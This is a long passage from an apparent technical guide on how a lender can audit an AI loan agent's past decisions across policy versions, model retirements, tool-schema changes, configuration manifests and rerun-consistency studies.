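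The register also doesn't show when a change reached the agent. If the lender corrected the register on 1 April but didn't update the agent's policy file until 3 April, a decline on 2 April at 42% followed the agent's old text, even though the lender had already corrected the register. The passage copied into the decision record is better evidence of which text the agent used.

Facts need both dates too. *Temporal Versioning*, an article on a health insurance claims system, describes a claim for birth control pills that the insurer might deny because it had wrongly recorded the patient as male. The insurer needed to correct the record retroactively but keep the old value to explain the denial. Suppose the applicant's employer later corrects the February pay from 3,000 to 2,900. The ratio becomes 43.4%, which is above the 43% ceiling, so the decline is right after all. For redress, the reviewer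 should use the corrected facts and the corrected rule, while blame depends on the facts and rule the agent had when it made the decision.

A lender may not need a bitemporal database for this. Fowler recommends that anyone who wants to explain an old bill consider a much simpler method, which is to store a detailed trace of the calculation when they make it. The record for D-0417 does this by including "decline above 0.40", which is enough to assign blame. Redress also requires the corrected history, but a lender with only a few policies can keep that in a table like the one above, as long as staff can't overwrite old rows.

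### Re-deriving old verdicts by machine

A lender with thousands of decisions would want software to check each one against the rules in force at the time. *Quipu* (Brown, 2026) describes a database for facts written by agents, in which both the data and the rules are bitemporal. When an agent submits a change, the software checks the state it would produce against the current policies, accepts or refuses the change, and keeps a signed verdict either way. Loading a new set of validation rules closes the old set instead of overwriting it, so the rules in force at any past moment remain available.

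To test this, Brown wrote a script in which simulated writers add records and someone amends a policy partway through. The test used no language model. The run produced 56 verdicts, and 50 of them were "satisfied", meaning the change met the policy. When the software re-derived those 50 using the rules and data of their time, it got the same results. All 50 failed under the amended rule, so a reviewer with only the latest rules would have wrongly reported them as breaches.

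The author created the synthetic benchmark, and the figures come from a single scripted run. All 50 failed under the new rule because of the amendment he chose, so that figure doesn't show how often a policy change would mislead a reviewer. Raising a ceiling from 40% to 45% changes the verdict only for applicants between those figures. The result does show that a database can repeat old checks exactly if software can evaluate its rules.

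The software could confirm which rules were in force for the six refusals, but it couldn't re-derive the outcomes because Quipu discards a refused change and keeps only the verdict. A lender that discarded declined applications and kept only the verdicts couldn't re-check those decisions.

Brown also ran the audit on five decisions by a real program that guards against risky code edits. The program had enforced a locally configured limit that was not among the stored policies. A lender could have the same gap if a developer wrote a maximum loan amount into the agent's software and nobody entered it in the register. A reviewer could not then use the register to check decisions based on that limit.

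### Results that outlive their approval

*Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses real archived records to give some idea of how many results a rule change can affect. It examines a research workflow in which a parser, a program that extracts data from files, worked out a numerical limit from reports, reviews and saved calculations. After the workflow had moved to a new parser with different rules, the researchers ran both parsers on the same 312 sets of records.

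Eleven of the 312 results changed. Six had a different number, four gained or lost a number, and one kept its number but the parser credited a different source for it. Comparing numbers alone would have missed that last change. This was a single migration, so a lender can't expect the same rate, but it suggests that a few changed results can go unnoticed in a large archive.

An approval can also lapse when the result stays the same. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this in synthetic cases, separate from the 312 records. In one case, the number was unchanged, but the reviewer's approval had relied on the previous policy and was no longer valid. Similarly, a lender's manager might approve a credit line in May 2025 that the customer first uses in July. The ratio of 39% passes both versions of C-12, but the manager approved the line under version 3. Whether the approval carries over depends on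 the lender's rules, which the lender can apply only if it recorded the approval as "approved under version 3" and not just "approved".

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that modify engineering designs. If a design changes after an agent has simulated it, the result keeps its historical status but doesn't automatically count as evidence for the new design. A loan record therefore needs a "complied when made" field that stays as it is and a separate field that shows whether the lender can still rely on the decision.

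### Tracing what depended on a replaced rule

The correction of 1 April affects more people than the one who complained. The lender should find everyone it declined between 1 and 31 March 2025 with a ratio above 40% and no higher than 43%. It can do this with one query if every decision record links to the policy entry that was applied.

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when such a link is missing. They ran GNU Make, a tool that rebuilds a file when something it depends on has a newer timestamp, on 24 synthetic scenarios. Make delivered correct and properly supported results in 18 scenarios when the policy was listed as a dependency and in 14 when it wasn't. Without the dependency, it failed in all four scenarios that involved an ordinary policy edit. Even with the dependency listed, Make succeeded in only one of the four scenarios where the edited policy kept its old timestamp. A method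 that compared the files' contents succeeded in all 24. A lender should likewise detect policy changes by hash, because copying or restoring a file can change its date or preserve an old one.

Good links also limit how much work has to be redone. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) simulated the approval of a new vendor in six tasks, then changed a privacy policy that affected one of them. A system that followed recorded dependencies repeated only that task, while a system without them repeated all six. Over three runs, the first system repeated 3 tasks and the second repeated 18, and both ended up current. The test was small, and Salas designed it himself. He also told the systems about the change, so they didn't have to detect it. He cautions that if a model accepts the wrong policy as applicable, the system will preserve the mistake. Tracing from the correct policy would then miss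 the decision.

Agents can also keep their own copies of a rule, as the loan agent might if it saved a note in its memory that "the ceiling is 40%". In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six remembered statements, including a restriction that a newer record had withdrawn. The agents could inspect the sources of two statements before deciding. In the main runs, with six models, they checked the source of the restriction about one time in five and followed the outdated version about three times in four. When the experimenter showed them the newer record, they followed it in 145 of 150 episodes.

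The scenario was artificial and the limit of two checks was tight. With four checks, agents usually inspected the right source. Still, the lender shouldn't rely on the agent to notice that a note is out of date. When the lender corrects C-12, it should follow the links from the policy to any notes based on it and replace those notes.

### Replaying against the past or the present

Several products offer to "replay" an agent's decision, but the word has at least two meanings. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes ordinary software that sits between an agent and its tools and allows an action, blocks it or sends it to a person. The software includes in each response a hash of the policies it used. It applies current policies to new requests, but replays an old request under the policies identified by that hash.

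USC Viterbi's *auditable*, an open-source tool, records what a decision relied on but replays the decision against live data. In its main example, an agent approves a vendor payment of $2,083.20 from a budget that covers it. Six days later the budget has fallen below that amount, so the tool reruns the decision with the new figures and reverses the payment.

Replaying a decision against live data can help an organisation decide whether to let a payment stand. It doesn't show that the approval was a mistake, since the budget was sufficient at the time. For the March decline, a replay in the VeriWeave sense uses the 40% ceiling and confirms the decision, while a replay against live data uses 45% and the new income field, and overturns it. Before buying a replay tool, a lender should ask which date it uses for the policy and which for the facts.

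VeriWeave also records the date someone learned of a rule separately from the date it applies. For example, its test cases treat the EU AI Act's requirements for Annex III systems as known in August 2026 but apply them only from 2 December 2027. In the developers' benchmark of 60,000 synthetic cases, the full system wrongly allowed no actions, compared with 6.65% without the part that handles policy versions over time. The benchmark's answer key uses the same logic as the system, so these figures show that this part works as designed but are weak evidence of performance on real requests.

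Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest that, before activating new policies, an organisation can also run stored cases through them and list every decision that would change. A lender could do this with version 4 before 1 June, and it should do the same whenever a tool changes. In July 2025, such a test would have shown that the applicant with monthly debts of 1,700 went from a decline to a pass, although nobody had changed the policy.

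### Policies that a model has to interpret

As-of checks work best on precise rules like "decline above 40%", but many policies also contain vague ones. Suppose paragraph 2 of version 3 had read, "The ceiling does not apply to applicants with substantial savings." The applicant had savings of 9,000, equal to three months' net income, and the agent read both paragraphs before declining. The reviewer can retrieve the text, its dates and its hash and still not know whether the decline complied, because the policy never defined "substantial". The model had to interpret the word, possibly differently in each case, and running it again would only produce another interpretation.

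Even people who study a text closely can remain unsure what it requires. The Korean addendum left unclear whether the companies it covered could have a further three-year grace period after March 2018. Bae found 189 company-years in which the two readings gave different results. The disclosures matched his own reading in 130 of them, and he does not consider the question settled. He also examined German rules on the minimum number of procedures a hospital must perform. The outcome under these rules can depend on whether there are "justified substantial doubts", a judgement he concluded a program can't encode.

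The reviewer can still narrow the question. The ratio was above the ceiling, so the decline was right unless 9,000 counts as substantial savings. Under the approach in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the verdict would be "undecidable", and the missing item is the lender's definition of "substantial". The reviewer could also look at how the lender treated similar applicants that month. If it approved nearly all of those with three months' savings, this decline was at least inconsistent, which may be reason enough to reopen the case.

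It is better to define an unclear term before the agent applies it. A Korean ministry publishes dated interpretations of unclear provisions, which the administration generally follows although they don't bind the courts. A lender could write similar notes, such as "from 15 January 2025, substantial savings means at least six months' net income". *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* notes that the interpretation of a rule can change at a different time from its text, so these notes need their own valid and transaction times. If the lender first wrote the definition in December 2026, it could use that definition to decide on redress but not to judge what the agent did in March 2025.

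Another option is to turn the whole policy into code. This makes every decision checkable, but the code may not match how people interpret the policy. In a separate test, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues had two people independently judge 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian rules, and the two agreed on all of them. VeriWeave matched their answer in 120 scenarios and flagged the other 30 for human review, although both people would have allowed them. The language model Gemma 4 31B matched them in 146. For C-12, it makes sense to put the ceiling in code, leave "substantial savings" to a person or a model, and record the interpretation they used.

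A lender might also want a model to carry out the as-of check, since a model can read policies that ordinary software can't evaluate, but the model may apply the wrong version. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Chinese civil cases from around the introduction of a new Civil Code in 2021. All nine scored above 70% when the new law applied and below 25% when the old law did. Most errors came from applying the new code to old-law cases, even though the models could usually tell which version a provision came from. A hint about timing raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on old-law cases from 20% to 47% at its medium reasoning setting.

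Newer models have since replaced several of those in the test and may do better. Either way, the lender can avoid the problem by having ordinary software select the policy text by date. The model then receives only version 3 and the interpretation notes in force on 10 March 2025, so its input doesn't include the 45% ceiling.

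## Identifying models, prompts and tools after they are replaced

A reviewer who has the right version of C-12 and the interpretation notes of the time can say what the rules required. Identifying the system that applied them is harder, because the lender doesn't control all the names involved. The record for D-0417 gives the model as "example-model-2025-01-20". By December 2026, the provider may have switched that model off, and a request that uses the old name may reach a different model.

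### What made up the agent

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes treating prompts, retrieval indexes, tool schemas and safety policies as versioned assets, and recording a person and a time for each change. The loan agent also has a few parts that are not on this list.

| Part | What identifies it | How it can change unnoticed |
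|---|---|---|
| Provider and platform | Company, service and API version | Two platforms offer the same model on different schedules |
| Model | Name requested and name returned | A name starts leading to another model |
| Settings | The request as sent, plus the provider's defaults that day | The provider changes a default |
| System prompt | Full text and hash | Somebody edits a shared template |
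| Tool schemas | Full text of each definition and hash | A field takes on a new meaning |
| Retrieval index | Document versions and the embedding model | A new embedding model ranks passages differently |
| Safety filters | Version and rules | The provider tightens them |
| Agent software | Code version | An update trims long contexts differently |

The embedding model turns text into numbers so that a search can find similar passages. If the lender replaces the model, the same search over the same documents can return a different paragraph of C-12.

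A configuration file shows only the settings a developer asked for. D-0417 lists "temperature 0", which limits the randomness in a model's choice of words. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company removed this setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now fail. An agent's software might retry without the setting, leaving "temperature 0" in the configuration file. The lender should therefore save the request that the provider accepted.

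Default settings can matter too. In *HindsightBench*, a method for testing what models remember about past dates, Jia (2026) warns that several services for 2026 models turn on retrieval or tool use by default. If the record lists only the settings the lender chose, a reviewer could assume that such a model worked from its prompt alone.

The configuration can change during a run. In November 2026 Google introduced a preview feature that searches a library of tools and loads their schemas when the model needs them. In December it added another that lets developers change the instructions and tools mid-conversation, according to its notes in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. If an agent uses these features, its records need to include the instructions and tools in force at each model call.

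### How long a model stays available

Providers replace models long before a lender may delete its loan records. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models about a year after release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a snapshot dated 19 February 2025, would have been a natural choice for a new agent in March 2025. Anthropic retired it on 19 February 2026, more than nine months before the complaint. By the day of the complaint, Anthropic had retired every Claude model it offered when the agent made its decision.

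| Provider | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests | A model from March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants; previews may get two weeks | They fail, unless the customer has arranged dedicated capacity | GPT-4o, two 2024 snapshots: shutdown on 14 January 2027 |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | They fail | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: retired on 19 February 2026 |
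| Google, Gemini API | In 2026, from the same day to more than three months | They fail or go to a newer model | Gemini 2.0 Flash: shut down on 1 June 2026 |

A lender that had used one of those GPT-4o snapshots could still have rerun the case when the complaint arrived, about six weeks before the shutdown. OpenAI announced the shutdown on 14 October 2026 with three months' notice, although its policy promises at least six months for generally available models. Lenders should therefore plan around each model's announced shutdown date rather than the general policy. OpenAI's list of models can include a shutdown date, which software can check daily.

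Sometimes a model is withdrawn without notice. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A lender that had planned to document either model just before its retirement would have been unable to test it for almost three weeks, and could not have known that access would return.

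Providers also retire the services around a model. OpenAI set 30 November 2026, the day before the complaint, as the shutdown date for prompts customers had stored on its servers. If a decision record identified such a prompt only by its OpenAI number, the lender could no longer look up its text. OpenAI's evaluation tools, where a lender might have kept its test results, had the same shutdown date. The lender should keep its own copies of its prompts and test results from the start.

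### When an old name leads to a new model

A failed request at least shows that the model has gone. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* described a shut-down model as "completely turned off", but Google has since begun sending requests for some retired models to their successors. Google gave gemini-3.5-flash as its example of a stable name and said that stable models "usually don't change". On 8 October 2026, it announced that requests for gemini-3.5-flash now went to gemini-3.6-flash.

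On 1 December 2026, the day of the complaint, Google began sending requests for gemini-2.5-pro to gemini-3.8-flash. A reviewer who reran a 2025 decision under the old name that day could have received a normal-looking answer from the newer model and treated it as evidence about the old one. Recent models carry the same risk. Google released gemini-4-argon on 13 October 2026 and will reroute requests for that model from 15 December, nine weeks later.

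Google announces these changes, so a careful team can keep up with them. But the software keeps working after a change, so a team that misses the announcement may not notice. The agent should save both the model name it requested and the name returned, and raise an alert if the returned name is not the one the lender approved. If a provider's response only repeats the requested name, the lender has to rely on date-stamped copies of the provider's release notes.

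The record must also name the platform, because a model's retirement date can differ between platforms. Google shut down its embedding model text-embedding-004 on the Gemini API on 14 January 2026, but listed the model's retirement date on its cloud platform as 1 April 2027. Anthropic similarly warns that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of its service have their own retirement dates.

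Updates are harder to detect when the name still points to the same model, as with OpenAI's repair of image understanding in September 2026. The lender can run a fixed set of test cases every week and look for a shift in the results. Answers vary between identical runs, so the lender needs enough cases to tell a shift from ordinary variation.

### A tool field that keeps its name

Tool changes are easier to spot if the supplier also renames the tool. In September 2026 Google replaced a version of its Antigravity agent, which runs code and manages files. The old file-reading tool, "read_file", took a position in bytes. The new one, "view_file", takes line numbers. Someone who finds an old call with the number 40 can tell from the tool's name whether it refers to bytes or lines, provided somebody kept the old definition. Google shut down the old version 18 days after releasing the new one.

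The lender's income tool gave no such clue, because its "net_income" field kept its name in July 2025 when schema 7 replaced schema 6.

A schema hash detects this change only if the supplier edits the schema. Suppose the supplier switched to a new payroll feed and left the description, "monthly income after tax", unchanged. The schema would still be version 6 with the same hash, and every later decision record would point to a definition that had become false.

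To catch that, the lender can query the tool every day for an invented person whose net income is 3,000 and whose gross income is 4,000. When the tool switches from net to gross income on 1 July, the result changes from 3,000 to 4,000, and the lender finds out within a day. The supplier would have to add the invented person to its payroll database. If the supplier won't do this, the lender can compare the tool's results with a few payslips each week.

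The better fix is never to change a field's meaning. The supplier should add a field called "gross_income" and retire the old one, so that software expecting net income fails visibly. If the supplier won't, the lender can rename the field using a small program between the tool and the agent. The lender should also save the supplier's original answer, because the renaming program could contain a mistake.

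Changes to a tool's description belong in the history even when the data stay the same. The model uses the description to decide when to call the tool, so a new sentence in it might lead the agent to skip a call it used to make.

### Weights that outsiders can't use

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and it can't run without them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a small, low-cost step, but it still retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves.

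The commitment means the evidence in the loan applicant's case may still exist, but it gives neither the applicant nor the lender a right to use it. Anthropic hopes to make past models public again but has set no date. It did not fully shut down Claude Opus 3, a popular model, but The Decoder reports that it has not committed to doing the same for future models. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise lasts only as long as the company, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if the company fails.

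A lender could still negotiate a contract requiring the provider to rerun a small number of disputed cases on the preserved model and sign the results. A court or regulator might order similar reruns in a serious case, but the provider could not comply if it had deleted the weights. The provider could also publish a hash of each model's weights at release, so that an independent examiner could later confirm that the preserved files matched it. A match would establish that the files were the ones released, but not that they were used to answer a particular request.

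Each of these arrangements depends on the provider's help, and a complaint about one loan is unlikely to justify the expense. Anthropic's commitment covers weights and a report on each model, with no mention of the serving software, safety filters or default settings in use at the time. A lender shouldn't count on preserved weights as part of its own records.

### Naming a model, describing it or keeping it runnable

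A lender can prepare for the loss of a model in three ways, at very different costs.

| Level | What the lender keeps | What a reviewer can establish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming it | Platform, requested and returned names, settings | Which model the lender used, and whether two decisions used the same one | A few lines per configuration |
| Describing it | Dated copies of the provider's documentation; the lender's own test cases and results | How the model usually handled similar cases, and which limits the lender knew about | Staff time and a test run for each version |
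| Keeping it runnable | Weights, serving software and suitable hardware | How the same model answers this case, or an altered version of it, today | Computing equipment and someone to maintain it |

A model snapshot's name is enough for many reviews. If an investigation finds that one snapshot misread payslips, the lender can use its name to find the affected decisions. But once people have forgotten how a snapshot behaved, they can't learn that from its name alone.

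To describe a model well after it is replaced, the lender needs to test it while it is still available. It might run 500 old applications through the agent and store every answer, which would take 10 million tokens at 20,000 tokens per application. Jia's full audit of Claude Haiku 4.5 used 10.5 million tokens and cost $29.45, so the computing bill for such a test can be small, although larger models cost more. If the stored answers showed that the model declined all 40 applicants with ratios between 41% and 43%, the reviewer could conclude that the March decline was normal for that model, but could not tell what caused it.

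The provider's documentation is a weaker description of the model, as its statements about knowledge cutoffs illustrate. A cutoff is the date at which a model's knowledge of the world ends. If the applicant suspects that a November 2024 news story about their employer counted against them in the agent's decision, a reviewer might check whether the story appeared before the model's stated cutoff.

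Jia compared models' stated knowledge cutoffs with measured ones. The test repeatedly asked each model which way the market had moved in a given month, with no other information. The measured cutoff was the last month for which the model's recall stayed above a low threshold. Of 15 models from seven vendors, 12 had a measurable cutoff, and seven of those had an official date for comparison. The measured cutoff was three to eight months earlier than the stated one for five of the seven, the same for one, and a month later for the other. For example, OpenAI stated a cutoff of December 2025 for GPT-5.5, but the measured cutoff was June 2025.

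The gap depends partly on how the end of knowledge is defined, because a model's knowledge tends to fade over several months. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses the first month in which accuracy on financial questions has fallen to its lower level. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) uses the last quarter in which accuracy stays above a midpoint between the model's earlier level and chance. Either definition could give a different date from Jia's for the same model. Jia's test also covered market movements, and a model could remember a company's troubles without remembering what the market did that month. The reviewer therefore can't use a stated cutoff to prove whether the agent knew about the employer. The cutoff is still worth keeping, along with the date someone read it, as Jia does, because vendors revise their documentation.

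A newer model is also a poor substitute for a retired one because its knowledge cutoff is later. When they saw the date, all six 2026 models in the test became more pessimistic about months when crises had occurred, a sign of hindsight. A 2026 model asked to reconsider a loan application from March 2025 might use its knowledge that the applicant's employer went bankrupt that autumn. Jia studied economic forecasts, so the size of the effect on loan decisions is unknown.

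Keeping a model runnable is an option mainly for lenders that use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Storing the weights is cheap, since a model with 27 billion weights takes 27 GB at one byte per weight, or 54 GB at two. It is harder to keep the software that runs the model, the drivers that software needs and a machine that still supports both.

The same weights can produce different behaviour at a different numerical precision, which is how finely the computer stores and calculates the model's numbers. Jia ran one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, at three levels of precision and measured how much more pessimistic it became about crisis months, relative to calm ones, when it saw the date. The effect was 19.3 percentage points at the reference precision and 17.2 in a more compressed version. At a higher precision it was 5.6 points, an effect that could have been due to chance.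 A lender that archived the weights but not the precision could later run what looked like the same model and observe different behaviour.

For routine consumer loans, naming and describing the model is probably enough, because most disputes can be settled from the recorded facts and the policy without rerunning the model. A lender that lets an agent judge free-text letters has more reason to choose an open-weight model and keep it runnable.

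### One manifest, one hash

The record for D-0417 references the policy, the prompt and the income schema separately. The lender can instead use a *configuration manifest*, a file that lists every part of the agent with its version and hash. Each decision record then includes the hash of the manifest itself.

A manifest for the March decision could look like this, with details invented where the earlier record doesn't supply them:

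```
MANIFEST        loan agent, configuration 31
Provider        Example AI, own API, version 2025-01-01
Model           requested: lender-default
                approved:  example-model-2025-01-20
Settings        temperature 0
Defaults        provider's list, read 3 Feb 2025    b7d0...
Prompt          loan prompt, version 17             9c42...
Policy file     C-12, version 3, as loaded          7be1...
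Tool schemas    income, version 6                   03fa...
                policy search, version 2            51ce...
                document request, version 4         d960...
Search index    credit policies, build 12           28ab...
                embedding model: example-embed-2
Safety filter   lender's rules, version 5           f314...
                provider's filter: version not published
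Agent software  release 4.2.0                       6e09...
```

HASH OF THIS MANIFEST                               e81d...
```

To produce one:

1. **Save each part the lender can copy**, and calculate its hash from the saved file.
2. **Build the manifest from what the software has loaded.** A list that somebody maintains by hand shows what they believe is running.
3. **Write down what the lender can't copy.** For the provider's filter, an explicit "version not published" is better than leaving the line out.
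4. **Use a fixed order and format, and leave out anything that differs on every run**, such as the start time. Otherwise identical configurations will have different hashes.
5. **Calculate the manifest's hash and store it with the manifest.**
6. **Put the hash in every decision record**, along with the model name that the provider returned for that decision.
7. **Create a new manifest whenever any part changes**, however small the change.

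The lender can't replace step 6 with a lookup by date, because two versions may be live on the same day. Ojewale and colleagues describe an invented bank that first releases a mortgage assistant to only some of its web and mobile users. Two customers who ask the same question in the same minute could then get answers from different configurations.

The hash in each record lets the reviewer group all the decisions made under configuration 31 and compare that configuration's manifest line by line with the next one's. A matching hash proves only that the parts the lender could observe were the same, so it wouldn't reveal that the payroll feed had changed while its schema stayed the same.

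Current documentation guidance doesn't cover whole agents. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the initial public draft of NIST AI 300-1 covers "only documentation of AI datasets and models" and leaves systems to future work. A lender could follow that draft in full and document its model well, but still have no documentation of the income tool, the prompt or the point at which a person must approve a loan. To support the claim "the deployed agent is the one we documented", *Auditable Claims* requires the record of each run to identify the model, the matching versions of the tool schemas, and controls such as approval gates, all of which must match the versions in force. In September 2026 the paper's first author proposed to NIST that a model's documentation should include the tool schemas versioned with it.

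### A register of who approved each change

Comparing two manifests shows what changed but not who allowed it or why. Those details belong in a *change register*, the lender's ordered list of change records.

Ojewale and colleagues keep technical entries written by software and decisions written by people in one log. A technical entry might record a changed prompt or tool configuration. People can record an *approval* of a change, a *waiver* that permits a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose, or an *attestation* that something is true, such as that an evaluation is complete. Each entry written by a person gives the name of the person responsible, their reason, the decision's scope, any conditions, and the supporting documents. Every entry in the log contains the hash of the one before it, so that later alterations can be detected.

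Had the lender kept such a register in 2025, it might have included these invented entries:

| Date | Change | Decision and owner | Reason | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2025 | C-12, version 3 to 4 | Approval, credit committee | Raise the ceiling to 45% of income after tax | Committee minutes |
| 1 July 2025 | Income schema, version 6 to 7 | Waiver until 31 July, head of credit | The tool now returns income before tax; staff will check every ratio against payslips | Supplier's email |
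| 9 September 2025 | lender-default, new snapshot | Approval, model risk manager | The provider is retiring the old snapshot | Results for 500 test cases |

The first entry would have made clear which kind of income the committee meant, and the second would have made someone notice the mismatch. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk uses could require an approval before any deployment. If the lender's software had enforced that rule, it would have found a new schema hash on 1 July with no matching approval and stopped the agent until a person made a decision. The waiver's end date also matters, because without one the payslip checks could lapse while the agent kept using gross income.

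A rule like this can also lead managers to sign without reading, if every corrected typo in a prompt needs a signature. The lender can let developers approve wording changes that pass the stored test cases, and require senior approval only for changes to the model, the policy or the meaning of a field. The register should include both kinds of change, since a small wording change can turn out to matter.

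To show that this is practical, Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program. Developers add a few lines to their training or serving code, and managers enter the reason and scope of each approval through a command-line tool. The researchers demonstrated that the parts work together and explained how the log would help in two hypothetical investigations. They didn't test it in a working organisation, so it is unknown whether managers would write useful reasons.

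They also caution that a trail shows the order of events but not whether one event caused another. If declines rose after 9 September 2025, the register would point the reviewer to the new snapshot, but weaker applicants that month could also explain the rise.

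## Establishing why the agent decided as it did

The record for D-0417 includes the agent's own reason for the decline, which is that the debt ratio of 42% is above the 40% ceiling. The record labels this a claim, and the applicant may fairly ask how the lender knows it is true.

An as-of check can justify the decline, because 42% exceeded the ceiling in force, but it can't establish why the model wrote "decline". The model might have reached the permitted answer because the application was written in clumsy English. If so, it could wrongly decline the next applicant who writes clumsily but has a ratio of 38%, which is within the ceiling.

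Organisations usually look for the cause by running the case again or by reading the agent's stated reasons.

### What a rerun holds fixed

A live rerun lets the agent query today's tools, so it tests only the current system. A frozen rerun gives the agent the recorded tool answers, in this case an income of 3,000 and paragraph 1 of version 3. It also needs the old model, which the lender's provider was already retiring in September 2025, so it is best done soon after the decision, usually before anyone has complained.

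Frozen answers don't cover new questions from the agent. D-0417 contains the applicant's income for February 2025, so if the agent asks for January in a rerun, there is no stored answer to return. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, recommends deciding in advance how to handle such calls. The lender could stop the run and count it separately, or pass the call to today's tool, though the rerun would then be partly live.

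The reviewer then has to decide what counts as the same behaviour. Khatchadourian distinguishes several levels of comparison:

| Level | What two runs must share | A difference it would reveal in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The outcome | One run declines, the other approves |
| Tool set | Which tools the agent called | Only one run searched the policy |
| Tool sequence | The order of the calls, including repeats | One run looked up the income twice |
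| Arguments | What the agent asked each tool | One run asked for January's income |
| Results | What each tool returned | The income was 3,000 in one run and 4,000 in the other |

Runs that match on arguments also match on tool sequence and tool set. They can still end in different decisions, so the reviewer has to compare decisions separately.

### Counting how often runs agree

Khatchadourian's main measure is *case unanimity*. A case scores 1 if all its runs agree and 0 if any run differs, and the result is the average over all cases:

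```
unanimity = cases in which every run agreed / all cases
```

The result depends heavily on the number of runs. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, the chance that *k* independent runs all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. A vendor who tests each case three times can therefore report a much better figure than one who tests the same agent eight times.

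The same arithmetic limits what a few reruns can establish about one applicant. An agent that declines an application only 37% of the time would still decline it all three times in about one of every 20 sets of three reruns. By that one-in-20 standard, the lender would need 29 declines in a row to rule out an approval rate of 10% or more for this application.

### What the studies found

The current version of Khatchadourian's study covers 2,957 runs in two invented workflows, one for investigating suspicious transactions and one for dealing with faulty data records. It compares 12 configurations, each combining a model, its settings and software, and one of the workflows. On faulty data records, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases but used the same sequence of tools for only 26%. On suspicious transactions, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B repeated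 its tool sequence more often than its decision, for 92% of cases compared with 86%.

GPT-OSS and Sonnet both scored 84% for decisions on the data records. GPT-OSS ran each case eight times, more than Sonnet did, so its decisions had more chances to vary. The equal score therefore suggests that GPT-OSS was the more consistent of the two under the conditions tested.

One data record contained a negative trade price. Sonnet chose to quarantine it in all three runs, but called the tool that alerts a person in only one of them. Someone comparing only the final labels would not have noticed the missing alerts, and neither would the person who was supposed to receive them.

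Khatchadourian discloses that the study's logs also had gaps. If the software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's reply, it filled in a default label, and the logs don't show where this happened. They also record a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the software never sent that setting. A lender whose software filled in "decline" in the same way would have records of decisions that its agent never made.

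These models date from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026 Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, ran two newer ones three times on each of 100 invented cases and kept the tools' arguments and results. The study measures agreement as the share of runs that match the most common one:

| Model | Decision | Tool sequence | Sequence with arguments and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
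| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

These percentages aren't comparable with the earlier 84%, because a case that splits two to one now scores 67% instead of zero. A score of 95.1% means that all three runs agreed on between 85% and 93% of cases, and 94.2% means they agreed on 83% to 91%. The newer models were therefore not clearly steadier than Claude Sonnet 4. The figures leave out 30 of the 600 runs because their groups lacked a valid record, and one condition ended up one case short of the planned minimum.

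The last column overstates how often something important changed, since it counts a reworded note to a colleague as a difference. But some differences affected what evidence the agent found. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always escalated. In one run, it worded its search for earlier fixes differently and found nothing, while in the other two it found a summary of 50 similar cases.

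Agents with less freedom may vary less. In a separate test, two small local models handled cases that all required the same four lookups. Their decisions, arguments and results repeated exactly in every case with complete records. A loan agent that always checks income, then policy, is more like the agents in this test than those in the open-ended tests.

### Consistent mistakes and missing calls

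Decisions can agree perfectly across repeated runs and still be wrong. *DFAH-Bench* also tested two AI checkers that judged whether a banking agent's proposed action complied with a written rule. Each checker judged 108 situations three times. The more consistent checker gave its most common verdict 98.7% of the time, but only 54.5% of its answers matched the rule. In 46 situations, it gave the same wrong verdict all three times. The other checker gave its most common verdict 93.1% of the time, and 82.6% of its answers matched the rule.

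Records can also agree when they are incomplete. Khatchadourian took the records of 48 runs that agreed perfectly and deleted the first tool call from each. The shortened records still agreed perfectly. Comparing them with a separate list kept by the software that executed the tools revealed every deletion. If the lender's recorder never saves policy searches, 29 reruns will all appear to have skipped the search.

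### Why identical requests get different answers

A model produces text one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Lowering the temperature favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the software picks the top one. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a small difference can grow. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a support agent handling a refund dispute, where a few different tokens can turn an order lookup into an escalation to a person and change everything that follows.

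Temperature zero removes the random choice between tokens, so identical requests should get identical answers, but often they don't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which an open-weight Qwen3 model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

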